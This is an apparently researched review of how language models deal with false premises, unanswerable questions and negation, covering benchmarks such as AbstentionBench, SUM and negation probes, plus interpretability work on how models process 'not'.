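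Newer models handle false premises better but still make many mistakes. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an honesty rate of 80.0% for that model on a redesigned, harder test, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2 asks 100 nonsensical questions from five fields. The model-ranking site Arena reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were far ahead of all others, and that extended reasoning made most other families worse at detecting nonsense. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model, added to Gostev's results page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, in May 2026, clearly objected to 34 of the questions and partly challenged another 39. A critique by Ashita Orbis, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the scores reward blunt refusal, and so measure a model's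 style of reply as well as its ability to notice nonsense. Because all 100 questions are nonsense, the benchmark also doesn't measure how often models object to sensible questions.

### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers exchange, has no seahorse emoji. According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a post on X on 6 September 2025 showed ChatGPT getting this wrong, and other people began asking other models the same question. In heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, ChatGPT alternated between yes and no while printing other emojis. Gemini and Meta AI answered directly that the emoji does not exist. They also had information about a blog post on the phenomenon, so their success may not carry over to a missing emoji that nobody has written about.

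The case involves two faults, a false belief that the emoji exists and a failure to stop after printing the wrong one. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two conjectures about the false belief, which could both be right, from Theia Vogel, who wrote the best-known analysis. Models may have learned the belief from the writing of the many people who wrongly remember such an emoji, or they may generalise, as a person might, from the many other sea animals in Unicode. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

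There is more evidence on the second fault. Vogel used the logit lens, a technique that decodes a model's intermediate state as if it were the final one. According to the retelling in *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), the late layers held something like "seahorse" combined with "emoji". *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation of what happens next. The model's last step compares its internal state with a stored pattern for every token and gives the closest matches the highest scores. Because there is no seahorse emoji, a similar one, such as a tropical fish or a horse, scores highest. The model can then read the wrong emoji in its output, so it corrects itself and tries again.

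Spicker blames the architecture, since the last step can't return "none of these", and adds that models almost never say that the emoji doesn't exist. Heise online's test contradicts the second claim and weakens the first. A model's vocabulary contains all the words needed to write "there is no seahorse emoji". Huang's mechanism explains what happens once a model starts to print the emoji, but not why it starts. The logit lens also provides only observational evidence. A stronger test would alter the model's internal state and check whether the output changed as predicted.

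One commenter on Hacker News describes asking ChatGPT why language models believe in the emoji. ChatGPT gave a sensible account of people's false memories, then added as a "fun fact" that Unicode does have one, and fell into the usual loop. This is a single anecdote, but it shows the same split as PhantomBench, since the model explained an error and then made it in the same reply.

Spicker also discusses the reverse mistake. Reddit users reported that models denied that "ununderstandable" is a word, although it follows the ordinary rules of English and its meaning is plain. If these informal reports are accurate, the models took the word's absence from dictionaries as proof that it isn't a word.

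Models can also accept a nonexistent thing as real because someone has written about it. A researcher invented an eye condition called bixonimania, and fake papers about it went online. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described it as a relatively rare condition, while Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. These models had false evidence to draw on, whereas PhantomBench's names come with no such evidence. A corpus search that included the fake papers would have wrongly discarded "bixonimania" as real, which is the opposite of the error Jung and Gonen worry about.

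## Benchmarks of questions that have no answer

A question can have no answer even when everything it mentions is real, because the accompanying passage or problem leaves out the information needed to answer it. Researchers have been writing tests with such questions since before chatbots were common.

### Making a question unanswerable

Early reading tests contained only questions that could be answered from the accompanying passage, so a program could do well by picking the phrase that looked most relevant. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to one of these tests to create SQuAD 2.0. They paid people online to write questions that seemed to fit a passage and had a tempting wrong answer in it. For example, one question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage mentions a 1937 treaty protecting whales but doesn't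 name it, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is mentioned next.

The best system of the time scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. Current models do much better. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), a Claude model answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions and a Gemini model 11.3%, while open-weight models without special training answered 29% to 51%. Some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the test. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 7 had an answer, so even a perfect reader would lose marks.

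Less laborious methods start with an answerable question and make it unanswerable. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a program that takes a maths problem, deletes a sentence containing a number, asks a language model whether the problem can still be solved, and keeps it if the model answers no. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite competition problems for a dataset called SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math). The model removed a condition or made it vague, added an impossible one, asked about something the problem never mentions, or deleted the question itself. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the rewrites and accepted 87% of them.

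### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench mostly from existing datasets, after reviewing 82 candidates. The final 20 datasets include SQuAD 2.0 and contain more than 35,000 questions. They tested 20 models and used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each reply was an abstention. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

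Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Scores varied far more between datasets than between these models. They were almost perfect on one set of unknowable facts and near zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions stripped of all details about the patient. Kirichenko and colleagues give these figures by type for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Why the question has no definite answer | Recall |
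|---|---|
| The facts may have changed since training | 95% |
| The user's intention is unclear | 82% |
| Nobody has an agreed answer | 79% |
| The answer depends on viewpoint | 73% |
| The accompanying text lacks a key detail | 69% |
| The question rests on a false statement | 53% |

The paper concludes that model size has almost no effect, since Llama 3.1 scored 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. Its averages for the Tülu 3 models don't fit this conclusion. These models start from the same Llama base models but have different post-training, and their score rose from 51% at 8 billion parameters to 66% at 70 billion. The effect of size seems to depend on the post-training.

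Results for newer models are patchy. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* has May 2026 entries for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. These models abstained on 62% to 68% of unanswerable word problems and never abstained on answerable ones. For questions about outdated facts, Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* reports abstention rates of 73% for Claude, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Gemini. The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 55 questions, and all three models date from 2025. The outdated-facts test is also less reliable for newer models, because its original version treats a question as unanswerable if the answer changed in late 2024, and a model trained later may have learned the new answer.

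### What reasoning training changes

The best-known finding from AbstentionBench is that training a model to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average. That figure is in percentage points and comes from two pairs of models:

| Reasoning model | Recall | Model it was made from | Recall | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 20 | 30% |
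| s1.1 32B | 43% | Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | 28 | 39% |

The average relative drop is about 35%. Both reasoning models answered slightly more of the answerable questions correctly than the original models did, so the training had worked as intended.

The test setup may have contributed. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the models' reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer:", which encourages the model to answer. Both models also learned to reason largely by imitating examples from other models. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers had a much smaller effect in the Tülu 3 models, where average recall fell from 53% to 51% at 8 billion parameters and from 67% to 66% at 70 billion.

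Training can make a model less likely to abstain on questions that have no answer. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on solvable maths problems, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading rewards guessing. The model's abstention rate on unanswerable word problems then fell from 30% to 8%. Song and colleagues counted only the exact words "I don't know" as abstaining, so a model that objected in other words would also have scored zero on this measure.

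*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of models, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary version, on questions from AbstentionBench and a set of arithmetic problems. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The versions in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, but the difference is in the same direction as in AbstentionBench's results.

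### A problem with a missing number

Suppose a problem says that James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each 60 metres long, and asks how far he runs in a week. He runs 3 × 3 = 9 sprints, so the answer is 9 × 60 = 540 metres. If the problem leaves out the length of a sprint, we can still work out that he runs 9 sprints, but the total distance is 9 × d, where d is the unknown length. That is 540 metres if d is 60 and 900 if d is 100, and the problem gives no reason to choose either.

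Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, who use this problem, define a missing premise in the same way. With all its conditions, the problem has exactly one valid answer, and without one of them it no longer does. They removed one number from each of 582 school arithmetic problems and compared the replies with those to the complete versions:

| Model | Abstained when a number was missing | Tokens, number missing | Tokens, complete problem |
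|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| s1.1-32B | 16.0% | 5,024 | 1,896 |

The first two models don't reason at length, and their replies were no longer than usual. The four reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as they did for a complete problem, and all but o1 abstained less often than GPT-4o. The exception of o1 shows that reasoning models aren't necessarily worse at abstaining.

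Most of the reasoning models that Fan and colleagues examined did notice that something was wrong. In 95.5% of its replies, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average by about the second step. But when Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more abstentions on unanswerable questions and also more on answerable ones, especially for s1.1. Some of the doubt is therefore a habit of style and is weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable.

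One question in AbstentionBench is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. It comes with four options but gives neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its base. In its reply, the model s1.1 writes that the length is missing, then assumes 5 metres because textbooks often use that figure. It tries other lengths, works backwards from the options, writes that it is going in circles, and finally picks an option.

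Models abstain much more often when it is obvious that information is missing. Fan and colleagues also attached questions to the wrong stories, such as one about cookies that ends by asking how many pencils someone has. GPT-4o abstained on 96.3% of these and DeepSeek-R1 on 84.3%. o1 abstained on 95% of AbstentionBench's school arithmetic problems, which omit the whole story, compared with 55.7% when only one number was missing. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 40 points.

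Noticing that information is missing also doesn't stop a model from accepting whatever the user supplies in its place. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem about 14 items that Jones sells at an unstated price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the total couldn't be worked out. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered $42. That answer is reasonable if the user is supplying the price, but in reading tests, models sometimes falsely attributed the user's invented figure to the passage.

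Newer models still have trouble with missing information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked a necessary detail.

People seem to do better than models, though the comparison is rough. Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed answers from 83 people, who recognised unanswerable questions well above chance and took about as long over them as over answerable ones. But the participants had seen examples of both kinds, and first had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models' prompt also warned that information might be missing, but the models wrote free-form replies without having to make that choice first. An explicit choice may help, since models in PhantomBench generally did better when asked directly whether an invented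 thing existed.

### Do models answer knowingly?

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) looks for evidence that reasoning models recognise an unsolvable problem before they answer it. It tested five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on problems from SUM. The prompt told them to add no assumptions and to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. This table gives the results for three of the models, before and after the remedy that the study proposes:

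| Model | Abstained | Answered anyway | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| with remedy | 60.9% | 15.7% | 23.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| with remedy | 73.9% | 14.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| with remedy | 75.3% | 12.4% | 12.3% |

Before the remedy, the most common failure was to keep reasoning until the 10,000-token limit. Such a reply is useless, but it doesn't give the user a false answer, so a low abstention rate on this test doesn't mean that all the other replies were fabrications.

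To find out what the models had recognised, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points and demanded an answer. More than half of the replies that would never have finished produced "I don't know" at one of these points, as did a smaller share of those that would have ended in a definite answer. At each interruption, the researchers also asked why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often gave the right reason. But that question reveals that the problem has a flaw, so a correct reply shows only that the model can find the flaw when told to look, not that it had already found it. Similarly, marking each gap in AbsenceBench helped models identify missing lines they had otherwise overlooked.

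The internal evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's activations to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But by then the model may have written "the length isn't given" several times, and the probe could be picking up those words. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* also reports that interrupted models had less confidence in "I don't know" when heading for a failure than when heading for a correct abstention. Together, these results suggest that the models often had usable information about the flaw but gave it too little weight, which falls short of showing that they erred "knowingly."

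In the remedy, the system inserts an instruction when the probe's estimate that the problem is unsolvable passes a threshold. The instruction warns of missing information, forbids guessing and tells the model to stop if its reasoning depends on anything undefined. Across the five models, abstention on 284 hand-checked unsolvable problems rose from 17–54% to 61–78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. The instruction is needed, because cutting the reasoning short without it made all three models with reported results give more unsupported answers.

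A false alarm in this system does little harm because the model can still answer after reading the warning. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested a stricter design, in which an internal signal triggers an abstention in place of the reply. At the middle threshold, a Qwen model abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions but also on 64% of answerable ones. Telling the model to abstain when necessary gave better results overall.

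### Where to draw the line

A helpful reply to the problem about James would be "nine times the length of a sprint, so 540 metres if each is 60". *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks conditional answers like this one and requests for the missing number above a plain refusal, and treats silently inventing the number as the real failure. The conditional answer would score zero on SUM, which gives credit only for "I don't know". AbstentionBench would probably count it as an abstention, because its judge is instructed to accept replies that point out a problem with the question.

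Small differences in those instructions can change which replies count as abstentions. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses almost the same instructions as AbstentionBench but also counts "making assumptions" as abstaining. The reply "Assuming 60-metre sprints, 540 metres" is therefore an abstention under its instructions, but may be an unsupported answer under AbstentionBench's. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), when models had no search results, 32.4% of their replies to unanswerable questions denied the question's premise. Counting these replies as abstentions would raise the abstention rates of some model families far more than others.

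Automatic judges also make mistakes. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time, and it was told whether each question was supposed to be unanswerable, which may have affected how it classified borderline replies. Such errors could explain a difference of two or three points between models, but they are much less likely to explain the drops of 20 and 28 points after reasoning training.

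An average over "unanswerable" questions can also hide opposite results. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a competition entry about conversations based on documents, reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku said it didn't know in 79% of cases where the documents had no answer, but scored only 0.34 out of 1 on questions that were too vague to answer, where it should have asked what the user meant. Most of these tests also leave out problems that are solvable but too hard for the model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench recognises only answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model that sensibly abstains from a problem that is too hard for it is marked as abstaining needlessly.

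### Why answerable questions belong in the test

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol on 0.2%. When a wrong answer replaced the correct one, Astra's abstention rate rose by only 11.1 points, the largest increase of any model. A test that used only the altered questions would rank Astra far ahead of Sol, although most of Astra's abstentions were not caused by the missing answer.

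The newest models show the same problem in *EarthRecord* (2026), where they use tools to answer questions about satellite images. Twelve of the questions have too little evidence for an answer, and each model tried them three times. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35. But on answerable recognition questions, Astra abstained in 38.8% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in only 4.2%. Astra typically abstained on those questions after two tool calls, mostly without looking at an image.

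## Tests of negated sentences and negative facts

AbsenceBench, PhantomBench and AbstentionBench seldom require a model to interpret the word "not". Research on how models interpret that word is older and began with models that could only fill in blanks. This research is relevant to absence because the correct answer to a question about something missing is often a negated sentence, like "no such paper exists".

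### Models that ignored "not"

BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) compared the probabilities BERT assigned to true and false endings of simple sentences. BERT assigned the true ending a higher probability in every affirmative sentence, such as "A robin is a", but in none of the negated ones. Its two most likely endings for "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird".

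Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, negated more than 42,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot".

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested models that write from left to right, as chatbots do, in *Language models are not naysayers*. In one test, a model is given two sentences, at least one negated, and must label the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. GPT-3 scored 26.7%, and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, scored 64.0%. Truong and colleagues caution that InstructGPT's training data may have included similar exercises.

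For a set of 381,300 true and false sentences, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, swapped words to make some statements false and negated about two-thirds of the total. The table shows how often Flan-T5, one of the best models they tested, judged each kind correctly:

| Example | Right answer | Accuracy on this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds | True | 86.1% |
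| Bills are never part of birds | Mostly false | 96.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies | Mostly false | 94.6% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies | True | 6.2% |

Flan-T5 answered "False" to almost any sentence that contained a negation. If all the negated sentences in the test had been false, the model would have seemed to understand negation well.

### Why text teaches few negative facts

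Kassner and Schütze suspected that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in their training text. *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites a count in which 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general text contain a negation. Negation is therefore common, but any particular negative fact is rare. Lions live in a few kinds of place, but there is no end to the places where they don't live, such as the ocean, the sky, desks and cars.

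Even a closed list contains far more negative facts than positive ones. Suppose a reference book covers 1,000 animals and 100 habitats, and each animal lives in three of them. There are 3,000 positive facts and 97,000 negative ones, and the book will print only the positive ones. Writers mostly deny things that somebody might otherwise believe, so many books explain that a whale is not a fish, but few mention that it is not an insect. This may be why BERT did much better on a small extra set of sentences that Ettinger wrote to sound natural. The larger version of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability in all the negated sentences in that set.

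A model therefore has to infer most negative facts from positive ones. It can infer that lions don't live in the ocean from text about them living in grassland, if its knowledge of their habitats is complete enough to rule out the ocean.

Kassner and Schütze tested whether BERT would handle negation better if its training text had as many negated sentences as affirmative ones. In a small experiment, they trained it from scratch on artificial text with this balance, from which it could learn that anything "good" is "not bad". The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences from its training text, but only about 20% of new ones. It did equally badly on new affirmative sentences, so the failure was not specific to negation. When they then trained it to label sentences as true or false, it labeled every new sentence correctly.

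Such feedback doesn't always carry over to other ways of expressing negation. García-Ferrero and colleagues trained the model Vicuna on affirmative sentences and on negated ones such as "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers". It then scored 96.1% on new sentences of that type, but 34.6% on sentences such as "Bricks are made of clay in no context".

### Judging a negative fact and writing it down

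Chen and colleagues tested models on 4,000 everyday facts, half of them negative, in two ways. One was a yes-or-no question, such as "Do lions live in the ocean?" The other was an instruction to write a true sentence from keywords, such as "lion, located at, ocean", where the model had to add a "don't" or an equivalent. Each prompt began with a few worked examples, half of them negative. These are the percentages of negative facts that models got right:

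| Model | Worked examples | Answering a question | Writing a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 2 | 81.0 | 15.9 |
| InstructGPT (second version) | 2 | 86.1 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT (second version) | 10 | 84.7 | 61.4 |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 85.7 | 78.4 |

Given two examples, InstructGPT rejected 86.1% of the false statements when asked about them, but when writing sentences it stated about half of them as true. It also answered 81.7% of the questions about positive facts correctly, so a habit of answering "no" doesn't explain its good score on the questions. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to associations between words and the scarcity of negative statements in text. Models did better when they reasoned step by step before writing.

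The keywords may have caused some of the errors. "Lion, located at, ocean" looks like a request for a sentence that places a lion in the ocean, and only the worked examples show that a denial is allowed. InstructGPT's improvement with more examples fits this explanation. The remaining gap resembles the one in PhantomBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro usually denied that an invented term existed but often defined it on request. In both cases, the models did better when asked directly whether a claim was true.

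### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

The most recent large test of negation comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Yoon and colleagues used six existing benchmarks of facts, logical reasoning and images to build 105,048 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the second question. For each model, they took the questions it had answered correctly without the "not" and measured how often its answer changed when they added the "not".

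Across eight models, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 60.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 48.0%, so newer commercial models share the problem. In the Gemma 3 family, the rate rose with size, from 39.1% at 4 billion parameters to 62.6% at 27 billion. Truong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger models ignored "not" more often among older models. When the 2026 models changed their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

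On average, the six open-weight models repeated an answer they should have avoided, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?", more often when they had been more confident in it, although one would expect confidence to make an answer easier to avoid. Models also tend to favour one substitute answer. If that substitute is Paris, "What is not the capital of France?" is harder for the model than the question about Spain.

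Few people would ask either question, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question that makes more sense. The scores don't show whether a model did this or overlooked the word, although measurements inside open-weight models suggest that "not" has some effect even when the answer stays the same.

The failure seems to be correctable with training. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on some of the pairs, requiring a larger shift when the model had been more confident in its original answer. Its rate of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on held-out questions from the same benchmark, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five, with almost no loss of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers raised the rate just as much, but mostly by teaching the model stock replies. The most common answer in each category went from about 9% of replies to about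 92%. A model can therefore reach a high rate of changed answers by giving the same answer to most questions in a category.

### Finding what "not" applies to

A reader also has to work out the scope of a negation, which is the part of the sentence it covers. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested whether models could find the scope in 1,078 sentences from real documents when given ten solved examples and no instructions. The paper studies systematicity, the ability to apply what one has learned to new combinations of familiar words. For example, someone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat".

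They asked for the same information in four formats:

| Format of the answer | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy out the scope | 76.0% | 56.9% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 69.8% | 22.6% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 32.6% | 24.5% |
| Mark each token as 1 (inside) or 0 (outside) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model that can copy out the scope of a negation can also give the last word of that scope, so most of the differences in score must come from the answer format rather than from negation. The models had to guess the task from the examples, and the score of zero on the last format probably reflects trouble producing a long row of digits. When the task was only to copy out the negating word, Qwen3-4B succeeded in just 64.3% of sentences. Qwen3-4B and GPT-J are both small, and GPT-J dates from 2021, so these results are weak evidence about current large models.

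### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Wording also matters for much stronger models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short arguments with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One begins "Savir must be at the party", and the model has to judge whether Savir will probably be there. He probably will, so the right answer to "Is it incorrect that it is probable?" is no. Read literally, "Is it not correct that it is probable?" has the same answer.

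On matched questions of these two types, the 29 models averaged 52.3% with the negative prefix ("incorrect" or "invalid") and 33.6% with "not". The gap was much larger for some of the best models:

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% |
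| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% |

Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50%, so a score of 17.5% means that Sonnet 4.6 usually gave the opposite of the literal answer. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" can also be a request for agreement, like "Isn't it correct that…?", in which case the answer is yes when the conclusion is correct. Under that reading, Sonnet 4.6 got about 82% of these questions right and Opus 4.7 about 79%, close to their scores with the prefix. For these two models, the gap seems to come more from how they interpreted the question than from a failure to understand "not".

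This explanation doesn't account for all the results. Gemma 4 31B would score only about 63% under the agreement reading, far below its 91.5% with the prefix. "Is it not probable that…?" can also be a request for agreement, yet models averaged 56.5% on it, about the same as on "Is it incorrect that…?"

Many of the models' errors on this benchmark were unrelated to negation. Hasan and colleagues scored each model separately on questions whose answer was yes and questions whose answer was no, and took the lower of the two scores. Only 9 of the 29 models got above 50%, because most leaned strongly towards one answer. Leaving out all the negated questions raised that number only to 10. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the scores measure quick answers.

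### What remains difficult for current models

BERT ignored "not" altogether, which seems to be a fault of early models and of models without instruction training. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024), most models tested already handled passages containing negation quite accurately, including passages that contradicted common knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors with "not" in the main logic puzzles by Bao and colleagues.

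By 2023, the gap between ChatGPT's ability to judge a negative fact and its ability to write one had already shrunk considerably. Tests of open models from the same period found a tendency to answer "False" to any negated sentence. Neither result shows how common these faults are today.

Commercial models from 2026 often repeat an answer that a "not" has ruled out, and their replies depend heavily on how a question words the negation. These results come from two studies that used unusual or ambiguous questions and did not include the strongest models of late 2026. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) listed negation among the apparent weaknesses of models at the time, but warned that a model's failures on a test are less reliable evidence than its successes. A model can fail because it misunderstood what the researchers wanted, but it would struggle to get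 a perfect score on logic puzzles without applying "not" correctly.

### Understanding "there is no such paper"

A model that understands negation perfectly may still be unable to tell whether a negative statement is true. It can parse "There is no conference called Methods in Intelligent Human", explain what would follow from it and translate it into French, all without any information about whether the conference exists. In the question about Spain, the model only has to exclude a positive fact it has learned, that the capital is Madrid. With an invented conference, it has no fact to exclude and has probably seen no text that denies the conference's existence.

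A model can process negation correctly and still fail to notice that something is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, handled "not" perfectly in the main logic puzzles but seldom abstained on the Arctic science questions that had no correct option. Many failures to notice an absence involve no negation, such as failures on the question "When did it first take place?" or on a poem with a missing line.

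Understanding negation helps when a source describes its own gaps. Drug labels warn that their Highlights do not include everything, and a reader who missed the "not" would take the Highlights for a complete record. That warning may be one reason the models Min and colleagues tested did much better on the Highlights than on partial lists of conference papers, which had no such warning.

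## Measurements inside models

When a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", the answer doesn't show whether the "not" had no effect or too little. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but only the developer can do it with a commercial one such as Claude.

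### Reading activations and changing them

If a probe learns to distinguish a model's activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones, the two sets of activations must differ. But the model may not use the difference, or the probe may have picked up something unrelated, such as the style of the questions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, and the label may describe only part of what the feature responds to.

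Researchers use steering and ablation to test whether a pattern or component inside a model affects its output. Steering adds a pattern to the model's activations as it runs, and ablation removes a pattern or component. If the output changes, and random changes of the same size don't have the same effect, the pattern or component can influence the output. It may still matter little in ordinary use, especially if the researchers had to make a pattern much stronger than it ever is naturally.

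Probes and sparse autoencoders often work worse on new material. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Position* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders as a way to discover unexpected concepts, but cites two large evaluations in which they did no better than simple baselines at detecting or steering concepts chosen in advance.

### How "not" and "amphibian" combine

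Research on negation provides the clearest evidence of a correct calculation behind a wrong answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave 648 pairs of prompts to base models of about 7 billion parameters. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with "frog" and "dog" as the answers. A model was right if it gave the correct word a higher score than the other one. The last column shows what happened when Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in the later layers:

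| Model | "Indeed" prompts right | "Not" prompts right | Scores moved the right way | "Not" prompts right, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

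A model's scores can move the right way and still give the wrong answer. For example, a model might score "frog" at 9 and "dog" at 3 after "indeed", but at 7 and 6 after "not". The "not" cuts the lead of "frog" from 6 to 1, but the model still answers "frog".

Zhou and colleagues think the models' accuracy was near 50% because of a bias towards the affirmative answer, not because the models were guessing. They looked for the origin of this bias in versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then partly recovered, although adding "not" shifted the scores in the right direction from an early stage.

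Zhou and colleagues then traced the calculation in Mistral and Llama 3.1. In Llama it goes roughly as follows:

1. In the first few layers, attention carries information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier can tell almost perfectly from the activations at that position whether the prompt contains "not".
2. Around layer 14, attention carries a combined concept to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Read with the logit lens, the output of this step favours "solid" when the prompt says "not gas", and "inland" when it says "not located near the ocean".
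3. The same step lowers the scores of some words for the original concept. "Not Europe", for example, counts against "Europeans".
4. Later layers turn the combined concept into particular answers. After a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature in layer 21 raises the scores of "Windows" and ".exe".
5. Around layer 17, other attention heads favour words that usually go with the original concept, such as "frog" with "amphibian".

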